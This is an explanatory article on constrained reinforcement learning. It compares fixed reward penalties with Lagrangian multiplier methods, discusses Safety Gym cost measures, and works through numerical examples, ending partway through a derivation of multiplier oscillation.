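# Constraint violations under fixed reward penalties and Lagrangian constrained reinforcement learning

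## What counts as a constraint violation?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At every time step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule (now usually a neural network) that turns observations into probabilities of actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to a time limit, and the return is the total reward collected in an episode.

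An agent that learns by trial and error can do dangerous things while it learns. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test tasks, gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. Early in training, the arm may flail at random, and a person may be standing next to it. To limit such harm, researchers often give the agent a second signal, the cost, which is usually 1 for each time step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. The designer then sets a cost limit, d, which is the largest average cost per episode they will accept. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises return while keeping cost under that limit. The simpler alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens, and hope that the agent learns to avoid it.

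### The constrained problem and three ways to attack it

The usual formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward function. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. For a single cost, with $r_t$ and $c_t$ the reward and cost at step t, the problem is

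$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big].$$

Here π is the policy, $J_R$ its expected return and $J_C$ its expected cost per episode. A policy with $J_C(\pi) \le d$ is feasible. Many papers discount later rewards and costs by a factor slightly below 1. The sums here are undiscounted, so d is the maximum expected number of unsafe time steps per episode.

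The constraint applies to expected cost. A robot that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth averages 25, so it satisfies the constraint at d = 25. Stricter versions of the problem restrict each state, or the worst fraction of episodes, but most benchmark results in this field refer to the average.

With a fixed penalty, the designer picks a weight λ before training, and the agent maximises $J_R - \lambda J_C$ without changing λ. This objective doesn't include the limit d, so whether the final policy is feasible depends on how well the designer guessed λ.

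A Lagrangian method keeps the weight λ, now called the multiplier, but adjusts it during training. After each policy update, λ changes by $\eta(J_C - d)$, where η is a small step size, $J_C$ is the cost and $d$ is the limit, but it never drops below zero. The penalty therefore rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and three colleagues published in 2017, computes a new penalty at every update. It does this by searching near the current policy for the policy that most improves return while keeping estimated cost within the limit. In theory, each intermediate policy then comes close to satisfying the limit, but CPO mostly failed to meet it in the first Safety Gym experiments.

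### Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, the family of simulated tasks used in most comparisons of these methods. In each task, a robot must move around a cluttered floor and do a job without touching prohibited objects.

There are three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely, so even driving straight requires coordinating the two drives. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and it has to learn to walk before it can do anything else.

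There are also three tasks. In Goal, the robot must drive to a marked spot. When it arrives, the spot moves somewhere new and the episode continues. In Button, it must press whichever of several buttons is lit. In Push, it must push a box into the marked spot. In all three, the reward includes a small bonus for progress and a larger one for success.

There are five kinds of clutter. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can pass through, but being inside one counts as unsafe. Vases are light blocks that the robot should neither touch nor move. Pillars are rigid obstacles. In the Button task, pressing a wrong button also counts as unsafe. Gremlins are fast-moving objects that the robot must dodge. The robot senses these objects through a coarse imitation of lidar, which registers each kind separately.

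Each combination of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements and is for debugging. Level 1 has some unsafe elements and level 2 has many. Across nine robot-task pairs, these two levels make up the 18 constrained environments. The simulator draws a new layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one safe path.

In Safety Gym, the cost is by default 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction, whatever its source, so the total counts unsafe steps without measuring how bad each one was. A robot that spends five steps crossing a hazard incurs a cost of 5, even if it also knocks over a vase during those steps. Twenty-five separate one-step contacts with obstacles cost as much as 25 consecutive steps inside a hazard. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object to this lack of distinction in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*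 and propose measuring how many unsafe steps occur in a row.

The suite provides the cost signal, but users choose the limit, d. Ray and colleagues used d = 25 with 1,000-step episodes in all their experiments, and later work has commonly kept that limit.

Safety Gym depended on mujoco-py, software that linked it to the physics simulator MuJoCo and lost support after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite to use MuJoCo directly. It also added two robots (a racing car and a four-legged "ant"), tasks with camera images, tasks for several agents at once, and a library of 16 algorithms. In its new velocity tasks, a simulated body earns more reward by moving faster but must stay within a speed limit. The suite keeps the Point, Car and Doggo robots, but Point and Car were retuned to stop them shaking, so scores on the old and new versions of a task are not quite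 comparable.

The limit is a real restriction on these tasks. Ji and colleagues report that PPO, a standard learning algorithm that receives no cost information here, ended with a cost nearly twice the limit on the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot and sixteen times the limit on the level 1 Button task with the Car robot.

### Three questions, three measures

"Did the method violate the constraint?" can mean at least three things, and papers often slide from one to another.

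Violations can be counted over the whole of training, to measure how much unsafe behaviour the agent went through on the way to its final policy. Such behaviour harms nobody in a simulator, but it matters if the agent learns on a physical machine or if the simulation is a rehearsal for that. Ray and colleagues saw simulation as a rehearsal because they expected training to move into the real world, since good simulators of complicated things like human behaviour would be hard to build. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) states that every policy from the start of training to the end should satisfy $J_C \le d$. Read strictly, this includes the untrained policy, which no learning method has had a chance to improve. The condition is more an ideal than a test that anyone expects to pass, and the paper allows for some trading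 of violations against reward.

A constraint violation can mean that the policy at the end of training has an average cost above the limit on the tasks it trained on.

The question can also be how safe the policy would be somewhere else. Random layouts help a little, since the final policy always faces arrangements that are new to it. But these contain the same objects, at the same density, for the same robot, and Ray and colleagues did not set aside separate layouts for testing. In his dissertation, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) writes that the benchmark, which he helped to build, is good for checking whether a learning procedure works but "not useful" for judging how safe a system would be once it was used outside the simulator, because its hazards are crude stand-ins even for those of robotics.

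The natural measure for the finished policy is **final cost**, the average cost per episode at the end of training. In practice, the average covers the last stretch of training. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) averages over the last 5% of 35-million-step runs, which is 1.75 million steps during which the policy was still changing.

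**Cost rate**, one of two common measures for the training period, is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of environment steps. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the limit is 25 per episode, a run exactly at the limit has a cost rate of 25/1,000 = 0.025, or one unsafe step in every forty. Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots for ten million steps, so a run at this rate would include 250,000 unsafe steps without exceeding the limit.

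**Summed excess cost** counts only what lies above the limit. Stooke and colleagues, who call it a cost figure of merit, define it as

$$\sum_k \big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big)_+$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy at update k and the subscript + turns negative numbers into zero.

The three can disagree badly. Take four imaginary training runs of ten updates each, with the same number of 1,000-step episodes between updates and a limit of 25:

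| Run | Average episode cost over the ten updates | Final cost | Cost rate | Summed excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 25 throughout | 25 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Oscillating | 50, 0, 50, 0, and so on | 0 | 0.025 | 125 |
| Early spike | 115 once, then 15 | 15 | 0.025 | 90 |
| Slightly over | 30 throughout | 30 | 0.030 | 50 |

The steady, oscillating and spiking runs have the same cost rate. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this problem with oscillation but still prefer cost rate on balance. The oscillating run has the lowest final cost of the four only because training stopped in a trough; one update earlier, its final cost would have been 50. The run that is slightly over the limit never produces a feasible policy, yet its summed excess is less than half that of the oscillating run, which is feasible half the time.

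Cost rate also depends on how long the agent trains. Suppose an agent averages a cost of 100 per episode for its first million steps and 15 from then on. After two million steps its cost rate is 0.0575, more than double the target. After ten million it is 0.0235, and the run looks compliant, even though the costs from the first million steps haven't changed. Ray and colleagues mention this problem for runs of very unequal length.

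With summed excess cost, later good behaviour cannot cancel earlier violations, but the measure has two other problems. It grows with the number of updates, so totals from two papers with different update schedules are not comparable. Sampling noise also inflates it, because $J_C(\pi_k)$ must be estimated from a batch of episodes. For Point and Car, Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. A policy whose true average is exactly 25 will come out above 25 in many such batches and below it in others. The formula adds up the overshoots and ignores the undershoots, so even a perfectly compliant run gets a positive score.

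One way to remove the dependence on length is to average the excess over training and divide by the limit, as *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, does. On that scale, the oscillating run above scores 0.5. The *CRAX* results also show how final cost can leave out violations earlier in training. On a task where a simulated humanoid must move under a speed limit, every method tested satisfied the limit at the end of training, but all except FOCOPS (a relative of CPO) had exceeded it along the way.

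Ray and colleagues report return, final cost and cost rate together, and they suggest ranking any agent that satisfies the cost limit above any agent that fails it. Between two agents that satisfy the limit after equally long training, one is better if it does better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other measure. This rule is harsh if taken literally, because a robot that stays in a safe spot and does nothing ranks above one that completes many tasks but exceeds the limit with a cost of 26. To compare algorithms across many environments, they divide each score by the score of unconstrained PPO in the same environment. For final cost, they count only the part above the limit, so that staying well below it in one environment cannot offset a violation in another.

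### Why keep cost apart from reward?

All of these measures require safety to be specified separately from the task. Ray and colleagues argue for this separation on practical grounds. A designer who includes safety in the reward has to choose the weight λ before training, without being able to work out what level of safety it will give. A weight that is too small produces an unsafe agent, while one that is too large may produce an agent that learns nothing. Even a weight that produces a safe final policy does not address safety during training.

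OpenAI's announcement makes the same case with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is worth the fines. With a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate. People can argue sensibly about a collision rate, but it is much harder to say how many trips should offset a collision, and the answer changes whenever the pay does.

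Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer. This is a good reason to have a limit, but it is slightly at odds with their use of cost rate as a measure. They defend that choice by arguing that equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk, whether above or below the limit. Summed excess cost is the better measure of a training run if safety saturates, while cost rate is better if every unsafe step does a small harm. Which of these is true depends on what the cost represents, such as gearbox wear or injuries, and cannot be determined from a benchmark.

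Their paper also overstates what constraints provide when it says that they, together with exploration that satisfies them, resolve both the problem of choosing a weight and the problem of safety during training. A CMDP only defines which policies are acceptable. As the paper acknowledges, the formalism doesn't specify how to keep to those policies while learning, which is left to the algorithm.

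A more basic objection comes from work on alignment, the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends. Reward functions that look right are often wrong, and agents exploit the errors. The objection is that a cost function can be wrong in the same way, so constrained reinforcement learning is, as Ray and colleagues phrase the critique, "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it".

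Safety Gym's level 1 Goal environments each contain a single vase, but hitting it does not count as a constraint violation. A robot could hit the vase in every episode and still score perfectly on all three safety measures.

Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning reward functions from human judgements can also learn cost functions, so nobody has to write them by hand. This is sound, but it shows only that constraints are compatible with other work on the problem. They also conjecture that separate "don'ts" are easier to learn and transfer better between tasks. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product helps little with the next. Their experiments did not test the conjecture about transfer.

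The objection is valid, since a limit on cost can be no better than the cost function. But it is not an argument for a fixed penalty, which multiplies the same cost function, mistakes included, by a weight that the designer also has to get right.

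## Why is a fixed penalty hard to set?

A fixed penalty needs almost no new machinery. At each time step, the training program replaces the reward r with

$$\hat r = r - \lambda c$$

and a standard learning algorithm does the rest. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, define this quantity formally and call it the penalised reward, although their own method goes on to adjust λ. With λ = 0.2, a robot loses 0.2 of reward for every step it spends inside a hazard.

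The cost limit d does not appear in this formula, so the designer has to convert it into a penalty for each unsafe step, and there is no general rule for doing so.

### Two policies and one price

Suppose a robot can choose between only two policies, and the cost limit is 25. The fast policy has a return of 20 and a cost of 60. The cautious policy has a return of 10 and a cost of 10. With a fixed penalty of λ per unit of cost, the fast policy scores 20 − 60λ and the cautious one scores 10 − 10λ.

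| λ | Score of fast policy | Score of cautious policy | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | Fast |
| 0.1 | 14 | 9 | Fast |
| 0.2 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 2 | 7 | Cautious |
| 1 | −40 | 0 | Cautious |

When λ is below 0.2, the robot always drives fast and exceeds the cost limit by 35. When λ is above 0.2, it always drives cautiously, which is feasible but leaves 15 units of permitted cost unused.

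A better feasible policy is for the robot to pick its style at random before each episode, driving fast 30% of the time. Its average cost is then 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25, and its average return is 13. No fixed λ makes this mixture score higher than all others. At λ = 0.2 the mixture scores 8, but so does every other mixture, including driving fast all the time.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one may not. Subtracting λc from the reward produces an ordinary process, so the penalised problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, even when the constrained problem needs a random mixture.

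The switch depends on the rate at which this robot can exchange safety for reward, here 10 extra units of return for 50 extra units of cost. A designer would learn that rate only by training both policies. The rate doesn't depend on the limit, so if the designer relaxes the limit from 25 to 40, the best mixture becomes 60% fast, with a return of 16, but the switch stays at 0.2. The rate does depend on units. If someone multiplies all the rewards by 10, the scores become 200 − 60λ and 100 − 10λ and the switch moves to λ = 2, although the task, the robot and the limit are the same.

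Real robots have many policies between the two extremes, which makes the problem milder. If a third policy has a return of 14 and a cost of 25, any λ between about 0.17 and 0.27 will select it. But if its return is only 12, no λ will select it, because it scores 7 at λ = 0.2, where the other two score 8.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing for constraints over fixed penalties throughout deep learning, prove that a suitable coefficient may not exist. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, where sin x equals ε. A fixed penalty with coefficient c minimises cos x + c sin x instead. That curve bulges upwards, so its lowest point is always at one end of the interval. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, which violates the constraint. If c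 is above 1, it is at x = 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes the objective as large as possible. Setting c to the correct Lagrange multiplier for the problem doesn't help, because the minimum is still at an endpoint.

Whether this applies to reinforcement learning depends on which policies the agent can reach. If every random mixture of policies is available, the gaps fill in and the curve of best return against cost is concave, so the worst outcome is a tie like the one at 0.2. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, note that the limit usually becomes a curved, non-convex surface when a neural network represents the policy, and then a fixed λ may miss the best feasible policy. The plain Lagrangian method, which adapts λ, also fails on the cosine example. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that it oscillates around the answer or stops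 at one end, and that they had to add strong damping before it converged.

### What happened when people searched

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of fixed penalties in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the paper that introduced CPO. They trained simulated robots with penalty coefficients of 1, 5 and 50, using trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. In the Ant-Circle task, a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle, but part of the circle lies outside the allowed zone. The ant maximised reward and accumulated very large costs when the coefficient was 1, but with a coefficient of 5 it minimised cost and never learned to collect any reward.

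The experiment tested only three coefficients, so a coefficient of 2 or 3 might have worked. These numbers also don't transfer to other experiments, because the cost included the usual 1 for being in an unsafe state plus a learned estimate of the chance of entering one soon.

Still, the result at 5 is worse than the two-policy example would predict, where the over-penalised robot still earned 10. One plausible reason is that a fixed penalty applies from the first update, before the agent has learned to move well. Suppose an untrained robot has a return of 1 and a cost of 50. At λ = 0.2 it scores −9, while a robot that stands still scores 0. An agent that learns to stand still may never find the policies that would have scored 8. In a related result from the same paper, starting a Lagrangian method's multiplier at 1,000 kept the simplest robot within its limit but could cut its return substantially,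 even though the multiplier could fall later.

In *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023) tried eight penalty coefficients, from 0.00001 to 100, on five simulated bodies in MuJoCo (Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Swimmer). The cost was the average torque on the motors, with a limit of 0.4. Coefficients of 0.1 or less often led to high reward and high violation, while coefficients of 1 or more usually led to low reward and low violation. No single value was good for all five tasks. On Ant and HalfCheetah, coefficients of 0.00001 and 0.0001 achieved high rewards of about 4,000 and 7,500, while on Swimmer a coefficient of 0.1 could reach a reward of 200.

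This sweep is weaker evidence against fixed penalties than it looks, because the agents were hybrids. One part of each agent learned from the penalised reward, but much of its data came from policies that an evolutionary algorithm selected on reward alone. Hu and colleagues blame the conflict between these two objectives for the runs in which violations rose during training despite coefficients of 1, 10 or 100. Adaptive multipliers did not solve the problem either, since no method in the paper's main comparison met the torque limit on HalfCheetah or Walker2d.

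Roy and colleagues measured how the search for penalty weights grows with the number of requirements. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. For each requirement, they tried seven penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination.

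With only the marker requirement, all seven agents complied and many also performed the task well. When the lava requirement was added, two of the 49 agents both complied and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents did both.

Almost any penalty weight works when the agent has to look at a marker, because doing so hardly interferes with walking to a goal. The weight has to be right when the agent must avoid lava, because the lava lies in its way. Searching a full grid of weights also takes the most work, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge or a better search method would reduce it. Their adaptive alternative, a Lagrangian agent, satisfied five requirements at once but failed at the task until they added a constraint that it reach the goal in 99% of episodes.

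A cleverer search can take fairly few training runs when there is only one requirement. Ramirez and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits with at most half of its connections active. They began with one coefficient that was too small and one that was too large, then repeatedly tried a value between the two closest candidates. After seven training runs, they reached a coefficient of 0.221 with 50.5% of connections active, within their tolerance of one percentage point. They present the seven runs as a burden, since an adaptive method can need only one. But training accuracy was at least 99.96% in every run, so an imperfect coefficient barely affected it in this case.

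In their other experiment, a small classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. They tried 20 penalty coefficients between 0 and 100, and none produced an average of 70%. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrangian method, and 15 of them produced an average of 70%, with an accuracy of 84%. The penalty run closest to the target had an accuracy of 74%.

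The multiplier settled at 1.83 in nearly all of the successful runs. The penalty sweep tested no values between 1 and 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep might have found a good one in that range. The comparison still shows that a poor step size mostly slows the multiplier's convergence, while a poor penalty coefficient changes the problem being solved.

Proponents of constrained methods also argue that an explicit limit is more transparent, even when a good penalty coefficient is easy to find. If a team states a limit, anyone can check whether the finished system meets it, and raising the limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. This is a fair worry about a product whose makers report only its performance. It applies less to benchmarks such as Safety Gym, where researchers compare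 final cost with a published limit whatever method they used.

### Penalising only the excess

So far the penalty has applied to every unit of cost, including the 25 that the designer permits. An alternative is to penalise only what exceeds the limit. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism. There are two common versions, with κ as the coefficient and the subscript + again turning negative numbers into zero:

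$$\text{squared:}\quad J_R - \kappa\,(J_C - d)_+^2 \qquad\qquad \text{exact:}\quad J_R - \kappa\,(J_C - d)_+$$

The squared penalty is smooth, meaning its slope changes gradually. This is convenient for optimisation, but the slope is zero at the limit, so a small violation adds almost no penalty. In the two-policy example, if the robot can choose any mixture, its cost settles at 25 + 0.1/κ. A larger κ brings the cost closer to 25, but it stays above 25 for any finite κ.

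The exact penalty has a kink at the limit, where its slope jumps from 0 to κ. In the example, each extra unit of cost adds 0.2 to the return. If κ is above 0.2, exceeding the limit lowers the penalized return, and because there is no penalty below the limit, the robot has no reason to stop short of it. A third kind of penalty, the logarithmic barrier, grows without bound as cost approaches the limit from below. Adding $\mu \log(d - J_C)$ to the return, with a small positive μ, keeps the policy feasible but makes it settle at a cost below the limit.

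| Penalty | Coefficient | Share of fast episodes | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | κ = 0.01 | 50% | 35 | 15 |
| Squared | κ = 0.1 | 32% | 26 | 13.2 |
| Exact | κ = 0.1 | 100% | 60 | 20 |
| Exact | κ = 0.3 | 30% | 25 | 13 |
| Exact | κ = 3 | 30% | 25 | 13 |
| Barrier | μ = 1 | 20% | 20 | 12 |

With an exact penalty, the designer only has to set κ above a threshold instead of finding a particular value. Milosevic and colleagues prove this under standard optimisation conditions: the objective is concave, the constraint is convex, some policy lies strictly inside the limit, and κ is larger than the optimal multiplier, which is 0.2 here.

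*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) had earlier introduced P3O, an algorithm based on the same idea. The paper's version of the theorem allows κ to equal the multiplier, which is slightly too permissive because at κ = 0.2, always driving fast scores 20 − 0.2 × 35 = 13, the same as the best feasible mixture. The proof also assumes that the best feasible policy maximises return minus λ-weighted cost. Convexity would guarantee this, but the problem isn't convex with neural network policies.

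In practice, the threshold is unknown for the same reason that the right fixed λ is unknown. Zhang and colleagues show that choosing a huge κ to exceed the threshold makes larger errors possible. Their algorithm judges a proposed policy using states that the previous policy visited, and the worst-case error from this approximation grows in proportion to κ and also with the distance between the two policies. They therefore rescale the estimated effects of actions on reward and cost to a common range before applying the penalty. They report that, with this rescaling, one fixed κ gives generally good results across tasks and performance is stable over a wide range of κ values.

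On the P3O paper's version of the ant-and-circle task, with a cost limit of 50, P3O reached a return of 254 at a cost of 46. PPO with an adaptive multiplier reached 190 at a cost of 28, and CPO reached 214 but exceeded the limit with a cost of 58. On a task of gathering apples while avoiding bombs, P3O's average cost was 0.51, slightly over the limit of 0.5.

An exact penalty differs from a fixed penalty on reward because it penalizes an unsafe step only when the policy's average cost over many episodes, $J_C$, exceeds the limit. This average can't be calculated from a single time step, so the algorithm has to estimate it from each batch and then apply a weight of either κ or zero. When $J_C$ is near the limit, noise in the estimate can switch the weight between the two.

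C3PO, an algorithm by Milosevic and colleagues, is designed to make a policy approach the cost limit more gradually. It applies the penalty whenever an update would use more than a set fraction of the remaining cost budget. They chose 5%, so a policy with a cost of 15 and a limit of 25 can add up to 0.5 in one update without penalty. The allowed increase shrinks as the remaining budget does. If the policy is already over the limit, the method reduces to P3O.

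They trained it for ten million steps on each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25. Its final cost was below the limit on six tasks, compared with four for PPO-Lagrangian, five for the PID-Lagrangian method and three for CPO, but it exceeded the limit by a wide margin on the other two. On the Button task with the Car robot, its cost was 53, the highest of the four methods. On the Goal task with the Point robot, it had the highest return of the four, 23.8, but its cost was 38. CPO had a return of 20.4 and a cost of 28 on that task, and PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 9.4 and a cost of 22.5. On HalfCheetah, its cost was only 13, and it earned about a fifth less than the two Lagrangian methods. So the improved penalty still produced some policies that were too risky and others that were too cautious. C-TRPO, an earlier algorithm by the same researchers that restricts each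 update to policies inside the limit, also ended below the limit on six tasks.

Another way to bring the limit into the penalty is to let the agent see how much cost it has already incurred. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds the running total to the agent's observations and applies no penalty until an episode's total passes the limit. The agent then receives a penalty for all the cost so far, followed by a penalty for each further unit.

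Jiang and colleagues derive a finite coefficient above which the optimal policy is certain to keep its expected cost within the limit. Calculating it requires the best achievable return both without any constraint and with a limit on every single episode, which a designer is unlikely to know in advance. A coefficient above this value also doesn't guarantee the best return possible within the expected-cost limit. In the two-policy example, any coefficient above 1/6 makes the robot drive cautiously in every episode, because the cost of each fast episode exceeds 25. The method works better if the robot can change style midway through an episode, since it can then drive fast until its cost budget is nearly gone. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues lower the coefficient by 5% at a time while recent episodes comply, so it isn't strictly fixed.

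### The case for a penalty

A fixed penalty makes the code and training simpler. Because λ never changes, the agent pursues the same objective throughout training, and a network that predicts future penalised reward doesn't become outdated through changes in λ. Any existing reinforcement learning program will work, and there is no multiplier to lag behind the constraint violations or overshoot its target. A fixed penalty saves little computing time, however. In two tests outside reinforcement learning, Ramirez and colleagues found that an adaptive multiplier made each run only about 5% and 2% slower.

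A penalty can also describe the designer's goal more accurately than a constraint does. If every unsafe step wears down a gearbox by the same amount, and the owner knows what a gearbox costs, λ is a real price and a sharp limit of 25 would be arbitrary. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties in such cases and reserve constraints for non-negotiable requirements. If the designer will accept no unsafe steps at all, a very large penalty is at least natural to try, since there is no allowance to leave unused.

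They also concede that moderate tuning of a fixed penalty is often good enough. This is compatible with the searches above, which show that a designer can't know λ beforehand and may need many runs to find it. The searches don't show how well the best λ performs once found. Spoor and colleagues examined that question in 2026 with a sweep of 25 multipliers.

Recent theory is also more favorable to penalties. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) studies agents that have no task reward and try to visit as wide a variety of situations as possible within a constraint. It uses a squared penalty and proves that the final policy comes within any chosen tolerance of both the best achievable value and the limit. The comparable earlier guarantee covered only averages over all of training, so low costs at one time could offset violations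 at another. For example, a run that alternates between costs of 50 and 0 would meet a limit of 25 on average.

Wolf and colleagues also cite earlier findings that methods without a multiplier can have fewer settings to tune and converge faster, because they avoid delayed multiplier updates. Their proof applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, and their objective differs from the usual return, so the result is encouraging for Safety Gym tasks but doesn't prove anything about them. They find the exact penalty easier to analyse when the objective or the constraint has kinks.

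Penalties and multipliers can also work together. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, criticise pure penalty methods for needing carefully tuned and often large coefficients, but add a squared penalty to a Lagrangian method so that it returns to safety faster after a violation. The main weakness of a squared penalty on its own is that its slope is zero at the limit, so in the two-policy example it restrains the robot only while its cost is above 25. If a multiplier supplies the weight of 0.2, the robot does not speed up again when the squared term falls to zero at the limit.

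## Why do Lagrangian methods overshoot the limit?

A Lagrangian method adjusts λ during training, so the designer doesn't have to guess it beforehand. But the adjustment lags behind the agent's behavior, because λ rises only after the agent has exceeded the cost limit and falls only after the agent has spent time below it.

### One pass through the loop

PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian repeat four steps until training ends:

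1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Average the episodes' total costs to estimate $J_C$.
3. Change the multiplier to $\max(0,\ \lambda + \eta(J_C - d))$.
4. Adjust the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.

With d = 25, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a batch that averages 45 raises λ to 0.12. If the next batch averages 15, λ falls to 0.11. It can't go below zero, because a negative λ would reward the agent for unsafe steps.

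Step 4 changes the policy only slightly, so the agent never fully adapts to the current λ. The estimate in step 2 can also be out of date. Stooke and colleagues ran 104 copies of the simulator and updated λ after every 128 time steps in each. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, or about eight updates, so its total cost included steps that older policies had taken.

Policy-gradient algorithms usually train a critic, a network that predicts future reward from the current situation. If a single critic predicts reward minus λ times cost, its predictions become wrong whenever λ changes. For example, if the agent can expect a future reward of 8 and a future cost of 20, the combined value is 6 when λ is 0.1 but only 2 when λ is 0.3. Stooke and colleagues instead train one critic for reward and another for cost, then combine their predictions using the latest λ. The separate predictions of 8 and 20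 stay correct when λ changes.

They also divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ, since a large λ can otherwise cause policy updates big enough to destabilise learning. Reward then has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost λ/(1 + λ), which add up to 1. At λ = 9, for example, reward gets 10% of the weight.

Many implementations pass the cost error, $J_C - d$, to Adam, the optimiser that usually trains the networks, instead of multiplying it by η. Adam divides a running average of recent errors by a running estimate of their size, so its first step is the same size whether the agent is 1 or 100 over the limit. The running average also adds delay. With Adam's default settings, if cost has been 50 above the limit for a long time and then drops to 10 below it, λ keeps rising for about 17 more updates.

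The right step size η depends on the scale of the rewards. The λ that a task needs grows in proportion to the rewards, so η must grow too for λ to reach that value in the same number of updates. Stooke and colleagues confirmed this on the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, where larger rewards had the same effect on training as smaller multiplier settings. Researchers often choose a multiplier that changes slowly. For example, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single λ with a network that sets a separate multiplier for each state. It uses a multiplier learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of its general learning rate, and an update interval of 200.

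### Raising λ takes violations

With the plain update in step 3, λ can't rise unless the agent exceeds the limit. Each update adds at most η times the excess, so over K updates

$$\sum_k \big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big)_+ \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\eta}.$$

The left side is the summed excess cost, estimated from the training batches. If λ starts at 0, η is 0.001 and the task needs a λ of 0.2, the agent must accumulate an excess of at least 200 before the penalty is strong enough. An agent with a cost of 60 and a limit of 25 adds 35 per update, so it reaches 200 in six updates. Raising η to 0.01 would reduce the minimum excess to 20, but ordinary fluctuations in cost would then move λ ten times as far.

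Starting with a high λ avoids the overshoot but can reduce return. In their 2017 paper on CPO, Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian (or "primal-dual") method that used the same kind of policy updates and normally started λ at 0. When they started λ at 1,000 instead, the point robot kept to its limit but could lose much of its return.

λ didn't recover because the update rule can lower it only slowly. Cost can't be less than zero, so λ can fall by at most ηd per update. In the point robot's circle task, with η = 0.01 and a limit of 5, λ would need at least 20,000 updates to fall from 1,000 to zero. In the apple-gathering task, where the limit was 0.1, it would need at least a million. Because λ fell so slowly, the robot was in effect training under a very large fixed penalty.

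### Why cost and λ keep swinging

After the initial overshoot, λ often rises too high and cost drops well below the limit. *Constrained Differential Optimization* (Platt and Barr, 1988) explained this by showing that the multiplier update makes an optimisation problem behave like a weight on a spring. Stooke and colleagues later applied this analysis to reinforcement learning.

Let x be the policy's parameters, f(x) the negative of its return, and g(x) = $J_C - d$ the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit. If the updates are small, training is close to a continuous process. With a dot for the rate of change over training time,

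$$\dot x = -\nabla f(x) - \lambda \nabla g(x), \qquad \dot\lambda = \eta\, g(x).$$

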